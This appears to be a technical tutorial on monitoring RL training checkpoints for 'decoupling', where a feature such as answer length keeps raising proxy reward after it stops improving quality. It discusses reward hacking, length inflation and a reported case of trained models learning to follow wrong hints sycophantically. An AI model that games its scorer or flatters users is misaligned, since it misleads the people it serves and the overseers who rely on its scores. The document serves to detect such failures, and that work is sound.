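# Tracking Feature–Quality Correlations Across Training Checkpoints to Detect Decoupling

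## What decoupling is and what has to be measured

Developers train a chat assistant first to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and then with reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, an automatic scorer grades them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers use an automatic scorer because people couldn't read that many answers. The scores tend to depend partly on surface traits such as length, bullet points or self-praise. Early in a run, those traits may well correlate with better answers. Decoupling is the point in the run when such a trait stops correlating with better answers but still correlates with higher scores.

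### The training loop

The model being trained is usually called the *policy* because it defines a distribution over responses to each prompt. Teams save copies of it, called *checkpoints*, during the run. Training maximises a score called the *proxy reward*, which can come from a reward model (a second network fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers), a language model acting as judge, or a fixed rule such as a unit test.

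Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the loop. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the optimiser adjusts the policy's weights. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, the policy writes a whole group of responses to each prompt, and what counts is how each response did against its own group. This relative score is the *advantage*:

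advantage = (response's reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

If four answers to a question about repotting a fern earn rewards of 1, 2, 2 and 3, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Training makes every token of the best-scoring answer more probable and every token of the worst-scoring answer less probable. If the best-scoring answer was also the longest, the update pushes the policy slightly towards long answers, whatever the reason for the high score. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that a group whose rewards are nearly all the same contributes almost nothing to the update, even if every answer in it was bad.

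Many recipes also subtract a *KL penalty* from the proxy reward to limit drift from the starting model, and training maximises the result. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and a frozen copy of the starting model, multiplied by a coefficient β that sets the penalty's strength. To estimate the divergence, each of the policy's own responses is scored by its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the frozen copy, and the scores are averaged. Most training on human preferences still used a KL term as of 2026, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Recipes for reasoning models and tool-using agents often have none, and Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, names GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models whose developers left it out.

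KL measures how far the policy has moved but not whether it has improved. The central criticism in *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) is that the standard dashboard, which plots reward and KL, can look healthy while quality falls. Detecting the fall requires a *gold judgment*, a more trusted and more expensive measure of quality that training does not optimise. Careful human graders or a stronger judge model can supply it. In experiments, a large reward model often provides the gold judgment and a small one serves as the proxy. Gold judgments also have errors, but the policy has not been trained to exploit them.

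Lambert calls the general problem over-optimisation and distinguishes it from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy gets better at earning the proxy reward, even on new prompts, but the proxy does not quite measure what it was meant to.

### Length in a chat assistant

A *feature* is any measurable property of a response. Length is a good running example because it is easy to count and has often caused problems. Suppose an assistant's early answers skip steps and run to about 150 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Longer answers include the missing steps, and both people and the reward model score them higher. Later in training, the answers already include every step, and any extra length comes from restating the question, hedging and summing up, but the reward still rises. *Reward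 Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces this preference for length to the human raters whose judgments shaped the reward model, who find complex answers hard to check and take length as a sign of thoroughness.

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) report a recent real case in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*. They trained two Qwen3 chat models with GRPO against a reward model for 400 steps, using eight responses per prompt. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark where a judge model compares answers without adjusting for length, the 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 66.6 to 85.8 while its answers grew from 1,139 to 2,374 tokens. On AlpacaEval, the same model's length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often it would win if answer lengths did not differ, fell from 40.1 to 33.9. They also trained a variant that reduces the reward for responses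 that are long compared with others to the same prompt. It scored 85.9 on Arena-Hard-Auto with only 1,377 tokens, so most of the added length was unnecessary even to score well with the judge.

The 8-billion-parameter model's answers also doubled in length, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, but its length-controlled win rate rose from 50.2 to 53.5. The same growth in length accompanied a loss in the other model. The length control seems to be a reasonable correction. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a rise from 0.94 to 0.98 in AlpacaEval's agreement with LMSYS Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers. But it is still a statistical adjustment to a judge model's verdicts, and scores from the start and end of a run can't show when the extra tokens stopped helping, so a team has to measure during the run as well.

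### Four series to log at each checkpoint

Suppose a team samples several responses to each of a fixed set of prompts at every checkpoint, and records the feature, the proxy reward and the gold judgment for each response. From these it can compute:

- The feature's mean, here the average length.
- The proxy association: how much the proxy reward changes per unit of the feature, among responses to the same prompt.
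- The gold association: how much the gold judgment changes per unit of the feature, again among responses to the same prompt.
- The *proxy–gold gap*: the mean proxy reward minus the mean gold judgment, on a common scale.

For the gold association the natural statistic is the *within-prompt slope*. With f for the feature and g for the gold judgment, it is

slope = Σ (f − f̄)(g − ḡ) / Σ (f − f̄)²

where f̄ and ḡ are the means for the response's own prompt and the sums run over all responses from the checkpoint. The proxy association uses the same formula with the reward in place of g.

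Comparing responses to the same prompt prevents differences in question difficulty from distorting the correlation. Hard questions tend to get answers that are both longer and worse, so the correlation across all prompts can be negative even when extra length improves the answer to every question. The within-prompt slope is also close to what training acts on, since each response's advantage is calculated relative only to other responses to the same prompt. But it doesn't control for other features. Longer answers may also have more bullet points, and the reward model may be scoring those highly rather than the length. A *conditional correlation*, which holds both the prompt and other named features fixed, partly separates these effects.

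The common scale for the gap needs a convention, because a reward model's score has no natural unit. One option is to express both measures in standard deviations of the starting checkpoint, counted from that checkpoint's mean. The gap then starts at zero by construction, and its trend is informative while its level is not. (Wang and colleagues define a "proxy gap" with the opposite sign, true reward minus proxy, for a single response.)

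The invented run below uses that scale. Slopes are per 100 extra tokens.

| Step | Mean length (tokens) | Proxy slope | Gold slope | Mean proxy reward | Mean gold judgment | Proxy–gold gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 400 | +0.20 | +0.20 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 600 | +0.20 | +0.20 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 200 | 600 | +0.20 | 0.00 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 300 | 600 | +0.20 | 0.00 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
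| 400 | 600 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Exactly one of the four series changes in each 100-step interval. By step 100 the answers have grown by 200 tokens, and reward and quality have both risen by the 0.4 that the slopes predict. By step 200 every answer contains the useful content, so the longer responses to a prompt differ from the shorter ones only in padding, and the gold slope drops to zero. This is decoupling, but the average length and the gap stay the same. By step 300 the policy has picked up a confident tone that the reward model scores highly, so the gap opens for a reason unrelated to length. Before step 400 the team adds a length penalty to the reward. The penalty is centred on the current average length, so the mean reward stays the same and only the proxy slope changes.

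In a real run, several of these would change at once. Suppose the average length had grown by another 300 tokens after step 200. The proxy reward would have gained 0.6 and the gold judgment nothing, so the gap would have opened after the gold slope fell. The gap is simpler to compute, and the main reason to track slopes as well is that they can change first. This prediction assumes that differences between responses from one checkpoint predict what happens when the whole policy shifts, which can fail if length merely accompanies whatever is improving the answers.

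The proxy scorer takes little compute to run, so the feature's mean and the proxy association are easy to measure. Measuring the gap requires gold judgments, and the gold association requires at least two per prompt.

### Weaker, zero and negative

A gold association can weaken to different degrees, which call for different responses. Suppose the proxy slope stays at +0.20 per 100 tokens while the gold slope falls from +0.20 to +0.05. Longer answers are still better, but each additional 100 tokens widens the gap between the proxy and gold scores by 0.15. This is ordinary diminishing returns, not decoupling, so a widening gap alone does not establish that a feature has decoupled.

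When the gold slope is zero, decoupling has occurred because more length raises the reward without raising quality. The harm is mostly wasted tokens and reading time. At a slope of −0.10, the padding has begun to obscure the answer, and every further 100 tokens lowers quality by 0.10 while the reward rises. The gap widens by 0.20 per 100 tokens in the first case and by 0.30 in the second. That difference would be hard to see on a noisy plot, but the sign of the gold slope distinguishes the two cases directly.

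The slope can also reach zero because responses get longer, even if the policy otherwise writes the same way. If quality rises with length up to 500 tokens and is flat beyond that, a policy writing 300-token responses has a positive slope, and the same policy pushed to 700 tokens has a slope of zero. Capping the length would fix that case, but it would help less with a policy that has learned to pad, because the policy could keep padding under the cap.

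Decoupling in this sense can occur well before what some researchers call reward hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for a proxy achieves lower true reward than the base policy. In the invented run, the gold judgment at step 200 is still 0.4 above its starting value, so by that definition reward hacking has not yet occurred.

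### Cases that resemble decoupling

Growth in the feature is most easily mistaken for decoupling. Length can grow because longer answers are better, as in the first hundred steps of the table. It can also grow for reasons unrelated to the scorer. The original GRPO divides each response's update by the response's length, so a bad long answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a bad short one. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) cites Liu and colleagues' finding that an optimisation bias in GRPO lengthens responses, especially incorrect ones. A run with this bias could show rising length and a proxy slope near zero.

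Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces them to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality. Investigators compared outputs for the same problem with and without creature words, and the reward scored the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This is a within-prompt proxy association measured in production. No drop in an evaluation had revealed the habit. The case shows a rewarded feature spreading, but OpenAI does not compare answer quality with and without goblins, so it is unclear whether the feature ever correlated with quality.

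Gold quality can also fall for reasons unrelated to the feature. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a field guide to failed training runs, lists "reward up, eval down" as one symptom among several. Others include a collapse in the variety of the policy's outputs, a changed evaluation, and outputs that shift after someone speeds up the software generating them. Verma also found that the ranking from a 36-example evaluation changed when he expanded it to 500 examples. His runs used rule-based rewards, but none of these faults depends on the kind of scorer. A fault that damages short and long answers equally lowers the mean gold judgment but leaves the gold slope roughly unchanged. If the outputs lose so much variety that all the responses to a prompt have about the same length, the slope becomes hard to estimate.

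Some reward models are wrong about the feature from the start. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school maths problems and measured how often each scored a correct answer above an incorrect one. One built on DeBERTa, an older and smaller language model, did so 83.7% of the time when the correct answer was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. A Llama-based model from AllenAI had the opposite bias, with 56.2% for verbose answers and 81.2% for concise ones. These biases existed before any policy had trained against the models. Maths answers are either right or wrong, so the figures may not carry over to chat, but they show that not every reward model favours longer answers.

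Laidlaw and colleagues count a reward as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. This excludes cases such as optimising the exact negative of the true reward, which would also make things worse but which nobody would call hacking. The same test applies to a single feature. If its proxy slope is positive at step 0 but its gold slope is already zero or negative, there was no coupling to lose. A monitor that checks only for *changes* in the gold slope would not flag the feature at any point in the run, so the starting checkpoint needs gold judgments too.

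## Theory: how optimisation changes the correlation between a feature and quality

When training makes high-scoring responses more likely, the traits those responses tend to have also become more common. A short formula gives the rate at which this happens, both for features such as length and for gold quality. It also explains how quality can rise and then fall even if the scorer never changes.

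### The covariance identity

For a given prompt, the starting policy assigns a probability to every possible response. We can model optimisation as multiplying each probability by exp(b × r), where r is the response's proxy reward and b is the strength of optimisation, and then rescaling the results to sum to one. At b = 0 this gives the starting policy. As b grows, probability moves towards the responses with the highest proxy reward.

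This reweighting is the exact optimum of a common training objective, the mean proxy reward minus a KL penalty with coefficient β. The strength b equals 1/β, so a weaker penalty means stronger optimisation. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) points out that no one can sample from this optimum exactly, because the rescaling requires a sum over every possible continuation of the text. The reweighting is therefore an idealised model of training.

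Now let q be any number attached to a response, such as its length or its gold judgment. Write w for a response's starting probability times exp(b × r). The mean of q is then

mean(q) = Σ q w / Σ w

Differentiating w with respect to b multiplies it by r, so the quotient rule gives

rate of change of mean(q) = mean(q r) − mean(q) × mean(r) = Cov(q, r)

Each small increase in optimisation changes the mean of q in proportion to q's covariance with the proxy reward *under the current policy*. This covariance is the average product of the two quantities' deviations from their means, and it is positive when they tend to be high together. Over many prompts, the rate of change is the average of the within-prompt covariances. Differences between easy and hard prompts do not contribute, because the reweighting happens separately for each prompt.

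If q is the proxy reward itself, the covariance is its variance, which is never negative. The mean proxy reward therefore rises as long as responses to the same prompt differ in score, whatever happens to quality. If q is a feature, the covariance equals the proxy slope times the feature's variance, so the feature increases whenever its proxy slope is positive and responses still vary in it. If q is the gold judgment, quality rises while its covariance with the proxy reward is positive and peaks when that covariance reaches zero.

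An invented prompt with three possible answers shows all of this. The terse answer has 150 tokens, a proxy reward of 0 and a gold judgment of 0. The full answer has 300 tokens, a proxy reward of 1 and a gold judgment of 2. The padded answer has 600 tokens, a proxy reward of 2 and a gold judgment of 1.

| b | Terse | Full | Padded | Mean length (tokens) | Mean proxy reward | Mean gold judgment | Covariance of gold and proxy |
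| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 255 | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.46 |
| 1 | 21% | 47% | 32% | 363 | 1.10 | 1.25 | +0.19 |
| 1.54 | 11% | 41% | 48% | 427 | 1.37 | 1.30 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 1% | 16% | 83% | 546 | 1.82 | 1.15 | −0.12 |

At first the longer answers mostly displace the terse one, which is the worst of the three. By b = 3 the terse answer has almost disappeared, so the padded answer can gain only by displacing the full one. The covariance changes sign because different answers are competing, even though the scorer and the quality of each answer stay the same.

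### Decoupling, the peak in quality and the gap

A feature can decouple before or after mean gold quality peaks. To see why, split the proxy reward into a part that depends on the feature F and a remainder u that is uncorrelated with it. Then

Cov(gold, proxy) = proxy slope × gold slope × variance of F + Cov(gold, u)

Suppose lengths vary with a standard deviation of 200 tokens, so the variance is 4 in units of 100 tokens, and the proxy slope is +0.20 per 100 tokens. If the gold slope is +0.10, length contributes 0.20 × 0.10 × 4 = 0.08 to the rate at which optimisation raises mean gold quality. Let the rest of the reward, which might track accuracy, contribute another 0.05. When the gold slope falls to zero, length has decoupled, but mean gold quality is still rising because of the 0.05. Mean gold quality peaks only when the gold slope reaches about −0.06, by which time longer answers are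 worse. A team that watched only mean quality would notice the problem late. If the rest of the reward made a negative contribution instead, mean quality would peak while longer answers were still better.

By the same identity, the proxy–gold gap grows at a rate equal to the variance of the proxy reward minus its covariance with the gold judgment. Suppose both measures start with a within-prompt standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. From the first step, the gap then grows half as fast as the proxy reward. The gap widens from the start for any imperfect proxy on this scale, so a steadily widening gap is normal during a run. The gain in gold quality per unit of proxy gain is more informative. Under the idealised reweighting, it equals the within-prompt slope of gold judgment on proxy reward.

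A gap can also be harmless. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold judgment plus a constant c. Each weight becomes exp(b × gold) × exp(b × c), and the second factor cancels in the rescaling, so training produces the same policy as the gold judgment would. The constant also cancels if it differs between prompts, and GRPO removes it explicitly by subtracting the group's mean reward. Wahi (2026) makes the same point in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* about picking the best of several samples, where adding a constant doesn't change the ranking.

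A proxy's errors do harm when they differ between responses to the same prompt. Wahi describes a production case in which an automatic revision to a system's prompt made its answers adopt a judge's preferred vocabulary. The judge's pass rate for explanation quality rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. The vocabulary was strongly associated with the proxy score but, at least when quality is measured by precision, not with the gold score.

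### What real training adds

Actual updates do not follow the exponential formula exactly. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a version that holds for any update. For each response, let ω be its probability after the update divided by its probability before. Let s be the response's score on some trait, their word for any measurable property, and let Δs be the change in that score. Then

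change in mean trait = Cov(ω, s) + mean(ω × Δs)

The new mean is the old policy's average of ω(s + Δs), where s + Δs is the new score. Since ω averages to one, mean(ω s) − mean(s) is the covariance of ω and s, so the mean changes by cov(ω, s) + mean(ω Δs). George Price published this equation in 1970 to describe how the average of a trait changes from one generation of organisms to the next. Biologists call the first term selection and the second transmission. For a small increase δ in b, ω is approximately 1 + δ × (r − mean reward), and the selection term reduces to δ times the covariance between s and the proxy reward, as before.

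In a neural network, ω on one prompt also depends on training on other prompts, because all prompts share the same weights. If the scorer gives higher scores to long answers to coding questions, an update on those questions may also lengthen answers about cooking, a change that the rewards for the cooking answers would not predict. One consequence of this sharing appears in the toy mathematical model in the essay *Physics of RL*. In the model, more diverse training makes the policy more likely to adopt reasoning aimed at reward in general, because such reasoning is rewarded in every environment, while a narrower habit earns reward only in some. A surface feature that the scorer rewards on every kind of prompt should have the same advantage over one that it rewards on only a few.

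Transmission matters when a response's score can change while its text stays the same. The transmission term is zero for length, which is fixed for a given response, and for gold quality as long as the judge stays the same. If a team replaces the judge or revises its instructions partway through a run, mean gold quality can jump with no change in the policy. The team can measure that jump by having the old and new versions of the judge grade the same stored responses. This problem is more persistent for measurements of a model's internal activations, because training can change how the network represents a concept.

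### How well the selection account fits

Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation on a simulated policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, which was small enough for exact calculation. The reward depended only on a hidden quality variable. Some actions also had a trait that correlated with quality but had no effect on the reward. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, an effect they call *hitchhiking*. The same effect has occurred in breeding. The geneticist Dmitry Belyaev selected silver foxes only for tameness, but they also developed floppy ears and spotted coats. A feature's growth and its positive covariance with reward therefore do not establish that the scorer responds to the feature itself.

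In their second test, the researchers trained a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic for 100 updates, each using 16 questions with eight responses per question. Except in a control without hints, every question came with a hint from another person, which was correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. To measure sycophancy, the researchers showed the model 512 other questions with two different wrong hints each, and recorded how much more often it chose a given wrong answer when the hint suggested it.

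When hints were correct 10% or 25% of the time, changing the hint had almost no effect at the end of training. When hints were correct 50% of the time, one of the three runs ended up following almost every wrong hint, and two of the three runs did at each of 75% and 90%. The control answered 99% of the questions correctly when given no hint. Averaged over the three runs in each condition, the cumulative Price estimate ended less than 1.6 percentage points from the measured change in sycophancy.

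This experiment also shows why the simpler identity can fail on new prompts. Following the hint on the evaluation questions always gives a wrong answer, so its covariance with correctness there is negative. A prediction based on that covariance would have been that sycophancy would fall, but it rose because following hints had been rewarded on the training questions. A monitoring set should therefore resemble the training prompts, at least for measuring the proxy association. The split between runs under identical conditions also indicates that the association at the start does not determine how far a trait will spread.

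The third test tracked 15 internal features of Qwen3.5-2B-Base while it trained on grade-school maths problems for 20 steps. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into many separate components. At the start, five features correlated positively with reward, five negatively and five hardly at all. To eliminate transmission, the researchers measured activations at layer 12 and trained only later layers. Across three runs, the estimated and measured changes at each step had a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02. Features with a positive initial correlation generally rose and those with a negative one generally fell, but most of the change happened by steps 3 to 5, while the model's accuracy continued to improve.

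These close fits show that a manageable number of samples can estimate the terms accurately, but they do not show that anyone can use the equation to predict a run. The Price equation is true by algebra, and both the estimate and the measurement use the policy *after* the update. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as accounting and say that a forecast would need extra assumptions about how the policy and the covariances evolve.

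The estimates also become noisier as checkpoints move further apart, because a few responses acquire very large values of ω. If the logarithm of ω is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a sample of 1,000 responses is only as informative as about 370 equally weighted ones. With a standard deviation of 2, that number falls to about 18. The noise may matter little for checkpoints one update apart, but it could make the method useless for checkpoints 100 updates apart. Sampling fresh responses from each checkpoint and comparing their means still works, though it does not separate selection from transmission.

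Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces another selection account, Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues, who developed it, report that it held up in tests on different reinforcement-learning pipelines and models. They are mainly interested in how misaligned traits spread, rather than in surface features and answer quality.

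It is still unclear how well the Price-equation tests would work at larger scale. Each sycophancy run used 12,800 training responses. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501 billion parameters whose reinforcement learning generated over 100 million rollouts, or complete attempts at a task, in four weeks. The algebra also holds at that scale, but long attempts by agents would make ω much harder to estimate.

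### Two ways a correlation can fall

Training pressure depends on covariances, but researchers often report correlations, which can fall for reasons with opposite implications. One is that the feature's value runs out. Suppose gold quality depends on the feature as an inverted U:

gold = aF − cF²

The slope is a − 2cF, so it reaches zero at F = a/(2c). If F is length in hundreds of tokens, with a = 0.40 and c = 0.04, quality peaks at 500 tokens. An extra 100 tokens raises quality by about 0.16 at 300 tokens and lowers it by about 0.16 at 700.

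The slope across a set of responses reaches zero at a mean length of 500 tokens only if the lengths are spread symmetrically. Real lengths often have a long upper tail, and the very long answers lower the slope, so it reaches zero at a smaller mean. With a standard deviation of 100 tokens and a skewness of 1, which is a moderate upper tail, that mean is 450. A team would then see decoupling slightly before the typical answer was too long.

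The other reason is that the responses become more alike. If gold quality changes by a fixed slope per unit of F, plus unrelated variation with standard deviation e, the correlation is

correlation = slope × SD(F) / √(slope² × SD(F)² + e²)

If the slope is 0.5 and the feature and the residual each have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 0.45. If training narrows the feature's standard deviation to 0.3, the correlation falls to 0.15, although a one-unit increase in the feature still predicts the same increase in quality. Statisticians call this *range restriction*. An entrance exam can correlate only weakly with grades among admitted students because the university rejected everyone with a low score.

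Reinforcement learning can easily produce the same effect. Once training has favoured answers of a certain length, nearly all the policy's answers may be about that length. A penalty on outliers would narrow the range further. The table compares four invented checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Gold slope | SD of feature | SD of other variation | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of run | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
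| Feature has lost most of its value | 0.15 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| Responses have become more alike | 0.50 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| Value and other variation have both halved | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

A monitor based on correlation alone would not distinguish the second row from the third and would miss the halved slope in the fourth. Teams therefore need to track the slope and the feature's standard deviation as well as the correlation. But the slope depends on the units of the gold judgment, so the scale has to stay fixed during the run. The slope is also harder to estimate when the feature has a narrow range.

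Range restriction also slows the feature's growth. The push on the feature's mean is the proxy slope times the feature's variance, and cutting the standard deviation from 1 to 0.3 reduces the variance from 1 to 0.09. If length stops growing after such a change, the scorer may still reward long answers as strongly as before. Similarly, the internal features that Soubki and colleagues tracked may have plateaued because they stopped being associated with reward or because the responses stopped differing in them.

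### What a correlation at the start guarantees

Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking covers only proxies that correlate with true reward under a *reference policy*, usually the starting policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) builds on this definition. The correlation, ρ, is the average product of the proxy and true rewards under the reference policy, after subtracting each reward's mean and dividing by its standard deviation under that policy.

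This correlation pools all prompts. A scorer could have a high ρ merely because it gives higher scores on prompts that tend to get good answers, even if it cannot distinguish good from bad answers to the same prompt. Such a scorer would not help training, since each response is compared only with others to the same prompt. A check at the start of a run should therefore also use the within-prompt correlation.

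Even a real correlation guarantees little once the policy has moved far. Liu and colleagues prove a lower limit on the gain in true reward, with both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy:

gain ≥ ρP − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − P²)

Here P is the gain in proxy reward, and χ² measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. If r is a response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy, χ² is the average of (r − 1)² under the reference policy. The result requires that the new policy never produces a response the reference policy could not.

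The limit follows from the same reasoning as the Price equation. The total gain in true reward is the covariance between the probability ratio and true reward, measured under the reference policy. The ratio correlates with the proxy, and the proxy correlates with true reward, but this does not ensure that the ratio correlates positively with true reward. The formula gives the worst case, which is positive only when the squares of the first two correlations sum to more than one.

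Suppose ρ is 0.6, the proxy reward has a normal distribution under the reference policy, and optimisation follows the exponential formula.

| b | Gain in proxy reward | Guaranteed gain in true reward | Gain if the two rewards are jointly normal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.15 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1.0 | −0.08 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2.0 | −4.43 | 1.2 |

All three rows are compatible with the same initial correlation. If the relationship between the rewards is equally good everywhere, true reward keeps rising. In the worst case, true reward collapses, because ρ barely constrains responses that were rare under the reference policy, and optimisation may make those responses common. The guarantee is already gone at b = 1, so a team cannot rely on a measurement from the first checkpoint for the rest of the run.

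### How many times quality can turn

Khalaf and colleagues study how true reward changes as optimisation increases, for methods that choose among a model's samples without changing its weights. The simplest is *best-of-n*, which draws n responses and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. Increasing n has a similar effect to increasing b. They find that mean true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point.

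As printed, the theorem requires only that true reward be bounded and non-negative, plus technical conditions on the selection method that best-of-n meets. These conditions are not quite sufficient. For example, suppose true reward is 1 for responses between the 50th and 80th percentiles of proxy reward and above the 99th percentile, and 0 everywhere else. Mean true reward under best-of-n is then 0.31 at n = 1, 0.41 at n = 2, 0.20 at n = 10 and 0.95 at n = 300, so it rises, falls and rises again, with two turning points. The proof fails because it applies a theorem about a fixed function to a function that changes with n.

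The result does hold if true reward has a single peak as a function of proxy reward. For any level of true reward, the responses above it occupy one continuous range of proxy scores. As n grows, selection steadily shifts probability towards higher proxy scores, so the mean true reward can rise through that level once and then fall through it once. Because this is true at every level, the mean cannot dip and recover. The same argument, reversed, applies if true reward has a single trough.

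Quality then either improves throughout, declines throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. Khalaf and colleagues call a rise followed by a fall "reward hacking" and a fall followed by a rise "reward grokking". Their use of "reward hacking" is looser than that of Laidlaw and colleagues because quality need not fall below its starting point. Khalaf and colleagues also study a softer selection rule, which picks among the n samples with probability proportional to exp(λ × proxy reward). They show that a turning point under this rule requires zero covariance between true reward and the proxy score, the same condition that the covariance identity gives.

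One of their experiments shows how a small flaw in the proxy reward can determine the outcome. They generated 60,000 responses to a single summarisation prompt and made true reward equal the proxy except among the top-scoring responses, where true reward fell as the proxy rose. Even when only the top 5% were affected, the softer rule with a well-chosen λ achieved 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50. This happens because the best of 50 samples has a 92% chance of landing in the flawed region, compared with 5% for a single sample.

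They also trained small reward models to imitate the preferences of a larger one and applied them to 12,600 responses for each of 800 prompts. With some of the small models, true reward rose and then fell. When a proxy conflicted with true reward from the start, the best choice was not to optimise. In that case, a team would see a covariance at or below zero at the first checkpoint, before any training.

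The one-turn result is a poor basis for deciding when to stop a training run. Even if gold quality has a single peak on every prompt, the peaks come at different strengths of optimisation, so the average across prompts can have several. Training also changes behaviour on different prompts at different speeds. Mean gold quality can therefore dip because answers to simple questions have become padded, then recover as answers to hard questions improve. Measuring the gold slope for each type of prompt would separate these two changes.

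## Correlations observed along training runs

A feature's gold slope is simple to define at one checkpoint but harder to follow through a run, because the responses must differ in the feature while the question, the policy that wrote them and the grading standard stay the same. Few published runs meet all of these conditions, and results from the others can be misleading in predictable ways.

### Estimating the slope at each checkpoint

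A team can track a feature as follows.

1. Before the run, choose a set of prompts with the same mix of requests as the training prompts, and keep it for every checkpoint.
2. At each checkpoint, sample several responses to every prompt, with the same temperature and length limit each time.
3. Score each response for the feature and for any *covariates*, meaning other features that tend to accompany it.
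4. Get a gold judgment of each response from a grader who does not know which checkpoint wrote it.
5. For each prompt at each checkpoint, subtract the mean from the feature, the covariates and the gold judgments.
6. Regress the centred gold judgments on the centred feature and covariates. The feature's coefficient is its within-prompt slope with the covariates held fixed.
7. Fit all the checkpoints in one regression that allows a different slope at each, with standard errors clustered by prompt.

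The regression in step 7 is

gold = m + (β + δ) × F + γ × Z + error

where m is the mean for a given prompt at a given checkpoint, F is the feature and Z is a covariate. The slope at the starting checkpoint is β, and δ is the change since then, with a separate value for each later checkpoint. Statisticians call δ a feature-by-checkpoint *interaction*. The covariate's coefficient γ should also be free to change between checkpoints, or a change in the value of bullet points could show up as a change in the value of length.

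A negative δ means the association has weakened. Decoupling requires β + δ to reach zero, and noise makes it easy to confuse weakening with decoupling. Suppose the slope is +0.10 at one checkpoint and +0.06 at the next, each with a standard error of 0.04. Only the earlier slope is statistically significant, but the change is −0.04 with a standard error of about 0.06, so there is no good evidence of a change. Nor is there good evidence that the later slope is zero, since its 95% interval runs from −0.02 to +0.14. A team should decide in advance how small a slope counts as no benefit, and declare decoupling only when the whole interval lies below that value.

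The team has to do the subtraction in step 5 separately at each checkpoint. Suppose that between steps 0 and 200 a policy's answers grow by 200 tokens and also become more accurate, for unrelated reasons. If the team subtracts one mean per prompt for the whole run, the later answers will be both longer and more accurate than that mean, so the regression slope for length could be positive even if length made no difference at either checkpoint.

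Clustering by prompt is necessary because a feature helps more on some prompts than on others. Extra length may help with a tax question at every checkpoint and never help with a request for a synonym. Eight responses to each of 100 prompts therefore carry less information about the average slope than 800 responses to different prompts would. A bootstrap can also account for this by repeatedly drawing whole prompts at random, with all their responses from all checkpoints, and refitting the regression each time to see how much δ varies.

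Controlling for too many covariates is as misleading as controlling for too few. If longer answers are better because they contain more worked examples, holding the number of examples fixed removes the benefit of length from the estimate, and the slope falls to zero even though longer answers are still better. The number of bullet points is a safer covariate when studying length, since the usual worry is that the scorer is responding to formatting. It is best to report the slope both with and without covariates.

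### Pooled and within-prompt correlations

Step 5 can change the sign of the result. In this hypothetical checkpoint, a judge grades answers from 0 to 10 and tends to give higher grades on more open-ended requests.

| Prompt | Lengths (tokens) | Gold judgments | Slope per 100 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convert 12 miles to kilometres | 100, 200, 300 | 5, 4, 4 | −0.5 |
| Explain a clause in a lease | 400, 500, 600 | 7, 7, 5 | −1.0 |
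| Plan a week of dinners | 700, 800, 900 | 9, 8, 8 | −0.5 |

For the lease question, the mean length is 500 tokens and the mean judgment is 6.33. The centred lengths, in hundreds of tokens, are −1, 0 and +1, and the centred judgments are +0.67, +0.67 and −1.33. Their products sum to −2 and the squared lengths sum to 2, so the slope is −1.0. Combining the three prompts gives a within-prompt slope of −0.67 and a within-prompt correlation of −0.82.

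Without the centring, length and quality have a correlation of +0.78 across the nine responses, with a slope of +0.53. Both are positive because nine-tenths of the variation in length is between prompts, and the dinner plans are the longest answers and the best graded. A scorer that favoured length would make the answers to all three prompts worse, but a team that looked at the pooled figure would conclude that length still correlated with quality.

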